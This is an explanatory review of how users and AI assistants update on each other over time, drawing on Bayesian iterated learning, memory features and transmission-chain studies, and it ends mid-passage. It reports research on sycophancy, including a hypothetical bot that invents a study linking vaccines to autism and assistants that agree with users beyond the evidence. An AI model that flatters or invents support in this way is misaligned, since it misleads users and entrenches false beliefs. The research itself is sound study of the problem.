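# Whose priors win when users and AI assistants repeatedly update on each other

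## The loop between a user and an assistant

People who consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT often bring a view, and the assistant's answer depends partly on that view. The user reads the answer, adjusts the view and asks again. Over many conversations this forms a feedback loop in which each side's words become evidence for the other. Researchers in cognitive science and machine learning have begun to ask whether such loops end at the user's initial beliefs, at the assistant's trained tendencies, or at positions more extreme than either.

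Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that films are getting longer, and asks an assistant whether they are or it is just her. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, use this example and expect that a chatbot will probably say yes, as it would if she asked whether films were getting shorter. The assistant replies that she has noticed something real and names two recent films of nearly three hours. She raises her estimate to about 75% and tells the assistant so. It offers more examples, and by the end of the conversation she is over 90% sure. A week later she asks for something to watch on a weeknight. The assistant has a stored note of the earlier conversation and suggests a few short films "since most run so long now". She takes this as further evidence that she was right.

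In Bayes' rule, her 60% is the *prior*, her belief before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable that evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. The *posterior*, her belief after seeing the evidence, is proportional to the product of the two: $p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$, where $h$ is the hypothesis and $d$ the data. Suppose she thinks an answer like the assistant's is twice as probable if films are getting longer as if they are not. Her odds then double from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is 75%. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next turn, so two more such answers take her to 12 to 1, or 92%. The arithmetic is correct, and it misleads her only if the assistant would have found long films for anyone who suggested that films are long, whatever the facts. Then the answers are equally probable under both hypotheses, and she should still be at 60%.

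How far an answer moves her also depends on how firmly she held the hunch. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coin tosses. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty both put the chance of heads at 0.5. If each then sees one more head, and neither began with any leaning about the coin, the first person's estimate rises to 0.60 and the second's to 0.51. The two people differ in *prior strength*, the amount of evidence it takes to move a learner off the prior, counted in equivalent observations. Measuring prior strength requires giving people new evidence and seeing how far their estimates move, because asking them what they believe does not reveal it.

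### What a prior is for a person and for a model

A person's prior at any turn includes what she learned from earlier turns. An assistant's prior is the part of its answer that comes from the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the next training run. During use, the only changes are to the context, meaning the text the model receives with each request, and to any stored memory that the software adds to it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) sets out the usual distinction between in-weights learning, which adjusts the weights, and in-context learning, in which a model learns from its context.

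Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, give the example of a model predicting how long a man will live from his current age. The age is data, and the rest of the prediction comes from the model's prior, which is what its weights encode about lifespans in general. They recovered GPT-4's priors by repeatedly turning its predictions into new data for it to learn from. This method relies on a theorem that a chain of Bayesian learners with a common prior converges to that prior. Most of the priors they recovered were unsurprising, but the one for coins was extreme, with most of its mass near "always heads" and "always tails".

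Describing a model as a Bayesian learner is an approximation. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can come close to Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but finds no theorem covering ordinary prompts and no justification for treating training as Bayesian updating. Li and colleagues measured one departure from Bayesian updating that is relevant to stored memory. They gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, which a Bayesian would treat as the same evidence. They then added new tosses to measure how many of them the old evidence counted for. The full record counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses, depending on the model, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. Assistants often store what they have learned about a user as a summary, so the influence of that memory may depend on its form as well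 as on what the user said.

*Preference training* also changes the weights, making a model more likely to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them (for correctness, helpfulness, whether users like them and so on), and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. Such training can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or validate the user beyond what the evidence supports, partly because people often like agreement.

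Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, divide sycophancy into two kinds. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery, such as telling the film-goer that she has noticed something real when her only evidence is two titles. Perspective sycophancy is a framing that mirrors the user's viewpoint, with or without endorsing it, such as the remark about how long most films run now. The definition of sycophancy needs the words "beyond what the evidence supports" because an assistant that drops a wrong answer after a user's correct objection also moves toward the user's view. Some researchers have classed this as "progressive sycophancy", but *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that it may be appropriate updating.

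If the film-goer is still over 90% sure weeks later, she has experienced *opinion drift*, a lasting change in position or confidence over repeated use of an assistant. A shift that fades by the next morning does not count.

### Turns, sessions and model versions

The loop runs on three time scales, and the model's prior behaves differently on each.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, divide each turn of a conversation into four steps. The user voices an opinion, the bot privately collects some relevant facts, the bot chooses what to report, and the user updates on the report. In their example, a user who is unsure about vaccines mentions doubts about the flu shot. The bot has two headlines, one about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and one about a child who had a severe allergic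 reaction. An impartial bot would pick one at random. A sycophantic bot reports the allergic reaction or invents a study that did find a link. The user in this model voices each view with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so about 70% of the time. As she grows surer, she voices that view more often, and the bot supports it more often. The bot's weights stay fixed throughout, while the context grows.

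Between sessions, the two sides are less evenly matched, because the user keeps last week's posterior while an assistant without stored memory starts again from its prior. Chatbots normally worked this way in their first years. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how that changed in ChatGPT. From April 2024 the system could save facts, mostly when the user asked it to. From April 2025 a background process also drew on past chats, and in 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a larger version that synthesises and revises the memories automatically. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code also takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback.

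*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) observes that with this kind of memory, a user does not have to restate a belief for it to influence a later answer, because the memory system can put it back into the context. The film-goer, for example, never mentioned running times in her second conversation. Memory's effect on sycophancy varies. When Jain and colleagues built memory profiles from two weeks of real chatbot use by 38 people, the profiles raised agreement in three of the five models tested and made no significant difference in the other two. Memory can also preserve an assistant's disagreement. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared earlier chats in which the assistant had supported a user's misconception with chats in which it had pushed back. With the Zep memory system, pushback lowered the later rate of sycophancy on moral questions from 24.8% to 15.7%.

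The slowest loop runs through training, which changes the model's prior itself. Companies collect users' reactions and use them to train the next version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says model providers typically put out a named release every few months, but its own interval can be far shorter. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report shipping a new version of a coding model, trained on users' responses, as often as every five hours.

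Training pools many people's reactions, so one user's hunch can shape the answers that strangers receive if enough others share and reward it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this invites *double counting*, in which people treat their own belief as independent evidence when someone else repeats it back to them. Users tend to regard the assistant as an outside party, but part of what it tells them may be their own earlier opinion.

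### Three outcomes and their signatures in data

The loop can leave users roughly where they began (the user's prior prevails), move them to the answers the model would have given anyway, or move them past both. Distinguishing these outcomes takes several measurements. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) defines two useful ones for opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Polarization is the variance of opinions, or how far people are from one another. Extremization is the average absolute opinion, or how far people are from the midpoint, regardless of side.

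In this example, half of a large group of users have views at −0.4 and half at 0.4. The assistant's answers are at 0 when nobody has stated a view. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

| Where the loop ends | Average position | Spread (variance) | Extremity (mean absolute opinion) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prior: half stay at −0.4, half at 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | Little change |
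| Model's prior: everyone at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | May rise or fall |
| Amplified, moving apart: half at −0.9, half at 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Rises |
| Amplified, moving together: everyone at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Rises |

The average is the same in the first three rows. A survey that tracked only the average would show no change, even though all disagreement vanished in one case and the group split into opposing camps in another. This can happen in more realistic models too. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who began at exactly 50% and talked to a bot that always answered sycophantically. About half became at least 99% sure of the false claim, and the others moved towards the true one, which leaves the average near 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that when a bot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user states, each user grows surer but the average belief across users does not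 change.

One remedy is to score each person's movement relative to her own starting side, as *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) does on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who goes from 30 to 20 and a person who goes from 70 to 80 each score +10, whereas a plain average of their changes would be zero. But someone who goes from 40 to 70 scores −30, which counts as moderation even though she ends up further from the midpoint. Counting how many people change their minds is an even cruder measure. In a study of 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, against 31% with a balanced chatbot and 33% with one that always reinforced their view. These results suggest that disagreement moves people, but they don't show whether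 the people who kept their opinions came to hold them more firmly.

A narrow spread of beliefs can also mislead, because it can look like compromise when a group has gathered near an extreme. Qiu and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own beliefs. The spread collapsed, but the groups had gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. It seems to us that the end point may also partly reflect the model's own leaning on each topic, since the same model played the authority and every member of the group. Separating the two explanations requires knowing what the model answers when no one has given it a view.

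Studies also need a comparison group, because opinions measured twice tend to drift towards the middle by chance. *Beyond Polarization* is a useful warning of this.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that after people deliberated with one another, spread fell on 40 of 44 survey items. But spread rose on only one item in the control group, so much of that apparent convergence would have appeared without any discussion. Similarly, when chatbot users' views seem to soften towards the model's, some of that change may have happened without the chatbot.

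Confidence needs to be measured separately from position, because it can change when position doesn't. The film-goer believed from the start that films were probably getting longer, and she still believes it at the end. Her prior prevailed if we look only at which side she is on, but that measure misses that the loop made her more certain.

None of these signatures shows whether an outcome is bad. Qiu and colleagues note that the influence of language models on people is not in itself harmful or irreversible, and a user who moves towards an assistant that is right is learning. An experiment by Batista and Griffiths shows that keeping a prior can leave people more confident in a wrong answer. They asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further sequences over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess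 something narrower, such as "increases by 2". With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot instead gave random even-number sequences that took no account of the person's guess, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

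## Repeated learning when everyone starts from the same prior

The loop between a user and an assistant is easier to understand if we start with *iterated learning*, a simpler process in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner who learned the same way. Linguists have used it to study how languages change, because people learn to speak from others who once had to learn themselves. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that if every learner follows Bayes' rule and starts from the same prior, the chain returns to that prior, whatever the first learner saw.

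### The proof, with an example

Each learner in the chain sees data $d$ from the previous learner and works out her posterior. She then picks one hypothesis at random from that posterior, so a hypothesis she considers 70% likely has a 70% chance of being picked. She produces new data from that hypothesis, and the next learner sees only those data. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people's choices often match their probabilities in this way.

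The chance that a learner picks hypothesis $h'$ when the previous learner held $h$ is

$$P(h' \mid h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d \mid h).$$

Each learner's hypothesis depends on the previous learner's hypothesis but not on any earlier ones, so the sequence of hypotheses is a Markov chain. Under fairly mild conditions, a Markov chain settles into a *stationary distribution*, a long-run mix of outcomes that doesn't depend on the starting point.

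To see that the prior is the stationary distribution here, suppose that one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. The data she produces then have probability $p(d) = \sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$, which is exactly what the next learner expected before seeing anything. The chance that the next learner picks $h'$ is therefore

$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_d p(d \mid h')\,p(h') = p(h').$$

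The first step is Bayes' rule with the denominator multiplied out, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under $h'$ add up to 1. So the next learner's hypothesis is also a draw from the prior, and so is every later one. Griffiths and Kalish explain informally why chains that start from a different distribution also converge to the prior. The starting data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

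In a hypothetical chain of people, everyone starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that films are getting longer. Each person hears one remark from the person before. Half of all remarks have nothing to do with running times, and the other half mention a film. When speakers mention a film, those who think films are getting longer choose a long one 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. For speakers who think the opposite, the percentages are reversed. The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Griffiths and Kalish's example, which uses two languages instead of two views about films.

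A listener who hears an irrelevant remark stays at 60%. If she hears about a long film, her odds go from 1.5 to 1 up to 13.5 to 1, which is 93%. If she hears about a short one, they fall to 1 to 6, or 14%. Averaging over the remarks she might hear, she has a 73% chance of picking "longer" if the speaker believed it and a 41% chance if the speaker did not. Repeating the calculation gives each later learner's chance of picking "longer":

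| Learner | First speaker thinks films are getting longer | First speaker thinks they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 41% |
| 2 | 64% | 54% |
| 3 | 61% | 58% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |

By the fifth learner, the first speaker's opinion makes almost no difference. Learners keep switching between the two views, and over a long chain about 60% of them hold "longer", which is different from each learner being 60% sure. Griffiths and Kalish show that the same shares emerge in a very large population where each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member.

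The proof requires that all learners share the same prior and the same way of learning, and that they know how speakers with each view tend to talk. It must also be possible for the chain to move from any hypothesis to any other. If every remark in the film chain mentioned a film and nobody ever named one of the "wrong" length, the first speaker's view would last forever. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, including limits on memory and experience from other areas of life, so a prior need not be inborn.

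### Speed, and the amount of information at each step

Iterated learning with random picks is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing samples from complicated distributions. Known results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply, including that the distance between the chain and the prior shrinks geometrically, by roughly the same factor at each step.

In the film chain the factor is 0.32, so each learner removes about two thirds of the remaining gap. The factor depends on how often listeners switch views. A listener abandons "longer" with probability 0.27 and the opposite view with probability 0.41, and $1 - 0.27 - 0.41 = 0.32$. In general, the factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these probabilities. The gap closes more slowly when communication is clearer. If every remark mentioned a film and speakers named the "wrong" length only 1% of the time,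 the factor would be 0.96, and it would take about 17 learners to halve the gap.

The *information bottleneck* is the limited amount of data that passes from one learner to the next. Before this proof, many researchers thought it explained why languages have regular structure, because regular languages are easier to learn from few examples. When learners sample a language from the posterior, the bottleneck affects only how fast the chain converges. In Griffiths and Kalish's simulations with 260 possible languages, a single language could last for several generations when learners saw more examples, but each language's long-run share stayed the same. A short chain with many examples per learner can therefore seem to preserve the original language while slowly losing it.

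### Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis

The outcome changes if each learner adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the film chain, a listener who hears an irrelevant remark assigns 60% probability to "longer", so she now always chooses it instead of choosing it 60% of the time. In the long run, 92% of learners choose "longer".

Any shared prior above 50% and below 90% produces the same 92%, so a weak bias has the same effect as a strong one. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007) argues that if culture can turn weak and strong biases into the same behaviour, natural selection has little effect on the strength of the bias, and the genes behind it can drift.

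For these learners, the bottleneck affects the endpoint as well as the speed. The share holding "longer" is 78% if a fifth of remarks are irrelevant, 92% if half are and 98% if four fifths are. Choosing the most probable hypothesis exaggerates the prior when learners often have to decide with little evidence, because they then all fall back on the hypothesis the prior favours. It does not always do so, since with no irrelevant remarks the share would be 50%, which is below the prior.

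Griffiths and Kalish found the same dependence in their larger simulation. Four of the languages were compositional, with each part of a word standing for one part of its meaning, and 256 were arbitrary lists of words. The two groups had equal total prior probability, so each compositional language started out far more probable than each list. When each learner saw one or two examples, only compositional languages appeared. Arbitrary ones became possible when learners saw three examples and appeared more often when they saw ten, but they never lasted long.

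These results come from chains with one learner per generation. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, which models language change in networks of speakers, cites later work in which pairs of learners and more complex populations behave differently from these chains.

### Contact with the world, and longer lessons

Nobody in the film chain ever checks a running time, so the true running times have no influence on where the chain ends. In Griffiths and Kalish's analysis, the world that speakers talk about has no influence either. Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*, drop some of the assumptions that separate language from the world, and their learners converge to languages that depend on the structure of the world as well as the prior. In their experiments with people, the languages at the end of the chains also reflected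 the structure of the meanings that participants had to communicate.

A small change to the film chain has a similar effect. Suppose films are not getting longer, and a random half of the learners check cinema listings instead of listening to the previous person. Suppose also that one look at the listings is as informative as a remark from someone who knows the truth. If learners pick at random from their posteriors, the long-run share who think films are getting longer falls from 60% to 49%. The evidence has a lasting effect because it now enters the chain repeatedly, as the prior does. The share stays above zero because each learner still starts at 60% and gets only one remark or one look at the listings.

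The original message can also survive without any outside evidence if the lessons get longer. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that the original hypothesis lasts indefinitely, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every learner, if learner number $t$ receives

$$m_t = \frac{4}{\mathsf{d}^2}\left(\ln\frac{t}{\varepsilon} + C\right)$$

examples. Here $\mathsf{d}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how different the original hypothesis is from its closest rival in the data it produces. $C$ is a constant that grows as the prior probability of the original hypothesis shrinks. If $\mathsf{d}$ is 0.5, the hundredth learner needs about 37 more examples than the tenth, and the thousandth about 37 more than the hundredth.

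The formula works because the chance of losing the message at any one step falls exponentially with the number of examples. With lessons of fixed length, small chances of loss add up until a loss is almost certain. With lessons that grow according to the formula, the chance at step $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, and the total stays below $\varepsilon$ however long the chain runs. The lessons must grow much faster when the hypotheses form a continuous range, such as all possible values of a number. Chazelle and Wang need slightly more than linear growth for this, although letting learners choose their teachers at random brings the growth back close to logarithmic.

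### Chains of people

A *transmission chain* is an experiment that passes material from one participant to the next and tracks how it changes. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran early ones in 1932. In the example that Chazelle and Wang retell, one person saw a picture of an owl and drew it from memory, the next person did the same with that drawing, and after about 20 drawings the owl had become a cat. This is a weak test of the theory because nobody had measured beforehand whether people's priors favored cats.

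A better test needs a task in which people's prior is already known. Psychologists had found that people learning how one quantity depends on another tend to expect a rising straight line, and that they learn this relationship with the least training. A 2007 experiment built on this finding by placing 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette in transmission chains. Each student saw a horizontal bar and adjusted the height of a vertical bar to match an unstated rule. After 50 training trials with feedback, the student answered 50 test trials without feedback, and those answers became the next student's training material. The students never met and did not know that anyone would learn from their answers.

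There were 32 chains of nine students. The first student in each learned from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs of values, with eight chains for each. Twenty-eight of the chains converged to a rising line, usually within a few students. Three ended on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student.

This is good evidence that the starting material loses its influence, but weaker evidence that the chains reproduced people's prior exactly. The three falling lines fit a prior that gives most of its weight to rising lines and a little to falling ones. They could also come from chains that had not finished converging, as two of the three had started from a falling line. Nine students per chain is too few to tell which explanation is right.

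Transmission chains have also produced patterns found in real cultures. Languages with only three colour terms usually have one each for light, dark and reddish colours. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports that colour terms move towards such common patterns as they pass from person to person, and attributes this to cognitive biases.

### Do language models return to a prior?

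Zhu and Griffiths relied on this theorem to recover the priors of GPT-4, a leading model in 2024 that is now long out of date. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps, with the temperature set to 1 so that the model sampled each word from its own probabilities. Its estimates of men's lifespans settled after about two steps, film running times after five and box-office takings after eleven. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, unlike when a model is retrained on its own output.

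They then checked whether the recovered priors predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch a gene off, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.72 for a prior that treats all strengths of effect as equally likely. But their average error was slightly higher, at 0.27 compared with 0.26. For proteins that switch a gene on, the recovered prior did slightly better on both measures. These results only modestly support the idea that the recovered priors reflect something GPT-4 uses elsewhere.

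*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) raises a more basic problem. The theorem requires learners to sample from a posterior, but models often give nearly the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1.

The coin task illustrates how this can mislead. The model is given the number of heads in 10 tosses and predicts the number in 100. A program then simulates 10 new tosses at the predicted rate, and the result becomes the model's next input. Suppose the model has no prior expectations about coins and scales up the count it is given, turning 3 heads in 10 into 30 in 100. The simulated tosses vary by chance, so the number of heads changes from step to step until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because a predicted rate of 0% or 100% produces the same count every time.

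A chain that starts at 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending at "always heads" and a 70% chance of ending at "always tails". A researcher who saw only the end points would conclude that the model's prior favors extremely biased coins. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior" and suggest that it may explain the extreme coin prior Zhu and Griffiths found in GPT-4. The starting rates in that experiment were 30%, 50% and 70%, so chains from a model that merely copied proportions would also have split about evenly between the two extremes.

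Their remedy is to start chains from different values and compare where they end. A true prior should give the same end point every time, while a copied proportion should not. They tried this on six models:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | At the extremes, in proportions that depended on the starting value |
| GPT-4o | Almost always at "always heads" |
| Gemma-2-2B | Away from "always heads" |
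| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around 50% heads |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly at low rates of heads |

GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like a model that copies proportions. GPT-4o seems to have done much the same, except that it avoided predicting zero heads, so the chain could stop only at "always heads". The two Claude models and Llama behaved as the theorem predicts, and none of them favoured both extremes. On the lifespan task, all six models reached similar answers from every starting value. Whether the method works therefore depends on the model and the question. The test did not include the original GPT-4, whose coin prior remains in doubt.

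When each learner in a chain copies the proportions it observes, every chain ends at an extreme, but the average across chains stays where it started. In survey data, this would look as if amplification were pushing opinions apart, even though no learner has an extreme prior or any wish to please.

### Telephone games between models

People ask assistants to rewrite, summarise and continue texts more often than to estimate coin tosses repeatedly. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested tasks of this kind in chains of 50 steps. In the first step, a model rephrased a text written by a person, took inspiration from it or continued it. In each later step, a fresh copy of the model repeated the task on the previous output. The experiment used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for each combination of model, task and text.

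Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that models have priors. They look for *attractors*, values that texts move towards from many starting points. For a property such as positivity, they fit a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}.$$

The attractor lies at $I/(1-s)$ and its strength is $1-s$. At a strength of 1, the final text's value does not depend on the original's, and at a strength of 0, there is no pull.

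They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it without changing its meaning. This fits the theory of iterated learning, since an instruction to keep the meaning ties each step more closely to the last and should slow the loss of the original. Toxicity had stronger attractors than positivity, reading difficulty or length, and it dropped quickly to near zero. But a straight line is a crude summary in some cases. For example, texts from the two Llama models ended up in two clusters of positivity, which no single attractor describes well.

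The results after one step often didn't predict the results after fifty. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Training also affected where the chains ended. Perez and colleagues compared two models with versions trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The chains of the further-trained versions moved towards shorter texts that were harder to read.

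Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, extended the chains to 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash and looked at qualities that matter more for belief, including how certain a text sounds. They wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but tones ranging from very hesitant to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions' certainty began between 2.4 and 7.2 and converged to about 4.4. Hesitant versions became more assertive and assertive ones less so, and the range shrank by 87.5%. The assertive versions still ended slightly higher on average (4.54) than the hesitant ones (4.29).

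So a chain of models does not necessarily make claims sound more certain. But converging to a moderate tone does not make the text well calibrated, because the final version sounds about equally sure whether the original was a guess or a boast. The value of 4.4 may also be specific to this experiment, which used one model, one topic and one instruction. The instruction, to "share the important parts" with the next agent, encourages the model to cut material.

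A news story with 26 marked details kept about nine of them, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, while hedges and quotations tended to disappear within the first few steps. A balanced text about data privacy kept, on average, fewer than one of its three original perspectives.

For each type of content, about 200 participants read either the original or a version that had gone through 100 steps of a chain and a final rewrite for a human reader. They rated the transmitted versions as more credible and polished, but found them less balanced and less emotionally resonant, and they remembered fewer facts from them.

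The final rewrite alone had a large effect on emotional texts. After 100 steps between models, 96% of anxious texts were still anxious. After one more step, in which the model wrote for a human, only 27% were still anxious, and more than half had become hopeful. The model appears to have different tendencies for different audiences, which complicates the idea that the chain converges to a single prior. Chains made only of models may therefore miss tendencies that appear when the model writes for a person.

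### Why a conversation is different

An assistant without stored memory resembles a learner in these chains because it starts each session from its prior. The proof does not apply to the user, because she keeps her conclusions from earlier sessions. Chazelle and Wang similarly point out that, in the experiments on people, someone who tried to play every role in the chain would fail to reproduce the result, because the method relies on each learner having no memory of earlier rounds. Within a conversation, the growing context gives the assistant a kind of memory too.

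In a chain, information also flows in only one direction. A speaker's remark depends on the speaker's beliefs, not the listener's, whereas the film-goer's opinion influences the answers she gets.

The proof also requires everyone to have the same prior, so it cannot show whose prior wins. If the film-goer starts at 60% and the assistant's weights encode a prior of 30%, they have no shared prior to return to and might end at her figure, the assistant's or somewhere in between. Finding out which would require a model of learners who start with different priors.

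## Repeated learning when the two sides start from different priors

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) used simulations and an experiment to show that when learners in a chain have different priors, those with stronger priors pull the chain towards their own views, because they change less in response to what others tell them. As a result, the chain often does not settle at the average of the learners' priors.

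### Strong and weak priors in one chain

In their simplest simulation, learners learn a grammatical rule, such as a way of marking plurals. Each learner hears ten sentences, estimates how often speakers follow the rule, and produces ten sentences for the next learner. Each learner's prior is a Beta distribution. A learner with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior reasons as if she had already heard *a* sentences that follow the rule and *b* that break it. She therefore expects a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*) to follow it, and the strength of her prior is *a* + *b*.

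Half of the learners had a Beta(2,1) prior, with a mean of 67% of sentences following the rule and a strength of 3. The other half had a Beta(1,10) prior, with a mean of 9% and a strength of 11. When everyone in a chain had the same prior, the chain returned to it, as the theorem for shared priors requires. The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two prior means. Learners with the weak prior ended up following the rule 36% of the time, compared with the 67% they would have reached in a chain where everyone shared their prior. Those with the strong prior only rose from 9% to 17.5%.

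A short calculation reproduces these figures. Suppose a learner has prior strength $s$ and prior mean $m$, and hears $n$ sentences of which $x$ follow the rule. Her new estimate is

$$\frac{s\,m + x}{s + n},$$

so her prior has a weight of $s/(s+n)$ and the sentences have the rest. With ten sentences, the weak prior has a weight of 3/13, or 23%, and the strong one has 11/21, or 52%. Averaging the two prior means with these weights gives 27%. Navarro and colleagues tried weighting each prior by its strength alone, and found that this slightly overstated the pull of the strong learners. The reason is that $s/(s+n)$ can never exceed 1, however strong the prior.

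A small minority can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no leaning, with a Beta(1,1) prior, and 5% had a Beta(100,1) prior, which expects almost every sentence to follow the rule. The average prior is 52%, but the chain rose to almost 80%. The effect is larger when lessons are longer. The result of almost 80% fits lessons of 100 sentences, while the same calculation with ten sentences gives only 61%. With 100 sentences, the learners without a leaning give their own prior a weight of just 2%, so they do little to pull the chain back towards 50%.

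The minority had even more influence when learners chose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling from their posterior, and almost everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth step. Unbiased learners who choose this way copy the proportion they hear, so a chain of only these learners would get stuck at 0% or 100%, as in Cui and Yu's coin task. But the biased minority can always move the chain away from 0%, so the chain can only get stuck at 100%.

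When learners have different priors, the number of examples each one hears affects whose prior wins as well as how fast the chain settles. Navarro and colleagues found that more communication brought two groups closer together, mostly because the group with the weaker prior moved.

The word "extremists" in their title is a little misleading, because influence depends on how strongly a view is held. They also simulated populations in which every learner had a different prior. The average belief moved noticeably only when the most extreme learners were also the most confident and were mostly on one side. When both sides had confident learners, their effects cancelled out. Beliefs became more alike in all six populations.

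Mixing learners can also affect one part of a belief more than another. In a simulation of people sorting eight objects into two categories, mixing hardly changed how much the objects within a category resembled each other. But it almost erased the differences in how evenly people divided the objects between the categories, which Navarro and colleagues had not expected. A user and an assistant might likewise come to agree on one aspect of a question but still differ on another.

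### Jurors who can read each other's votes

In another example, a jury of 12 takes a straw poll by passing round a notepad. The paper is thin, so each juror can read the previous juror's vote from the marks it left. The jurors have all heard the same evidence, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff should win. But each also treats the previous vote as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time.

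If the previous juror voted for the plaintiff, the next juror's confidence in the plaintiff rises to 93%. If the previous juror voted for the defendant, that confidence falls to 14%. Each juror votes for the plaintiff with that probability. From one juror to the next, the vote therefore switches from the plaintiff to the defendant 7% of the time and in the other direction 14% of the time, so in the long run 67% of votes go to the plaintiff. The most likely result is that all 12 jurors vote for the plaintiff, and the next most likely is that all 12 vote for the defendant.

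The jurors all have the same prior, but the chain does not return to it because they are wrong about where the votes come from. Navarro and colleagues explain the result as double counting. The trial shaped both each juror's own view and the vote she reads, so she counts the same evidence twice. The jurors end up overconfident as a group, even though each has too little confidence in her own judgement.

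Navarro and colleagues then replaced half of the jury with stubborn jurors who ignore the previous vote and think the plaintiff has a 40% chance of being right. The average prior is now 50%, but they report that only 43% of votes go to the plaintiff. Their formulas give 45% if jurors treat votes as 90% reliable, and 43% if jurors treat them as 95% reliable, the figure in an earlier version of the paper (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017). With either figure, the stubborn jurors largely determine the outcome, though nothing in the example makes them better informed than the others.

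### Australians, Americans and an election

Navarro and colleagues tested these ideas on people shortly before the 2016 Australian election. They asked Americans recruited online and students in Sydney to predict who would be prime minister afterwards. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired prime ministers, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of the United Kingdom.

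One group of 80 people gave a probability for each name. The Australians gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35%, while the Americans spread their probabilities almost evenly. Another 320 people imagined hearing a recommendation in a bar from a friend who follows Australian politics closely but has had several drinks. The researchers picked the recommended name at random. About 60% of the Americans followed the advice, but the Australians tended to choose Turnbull whatever the friend said (58% of their answers).

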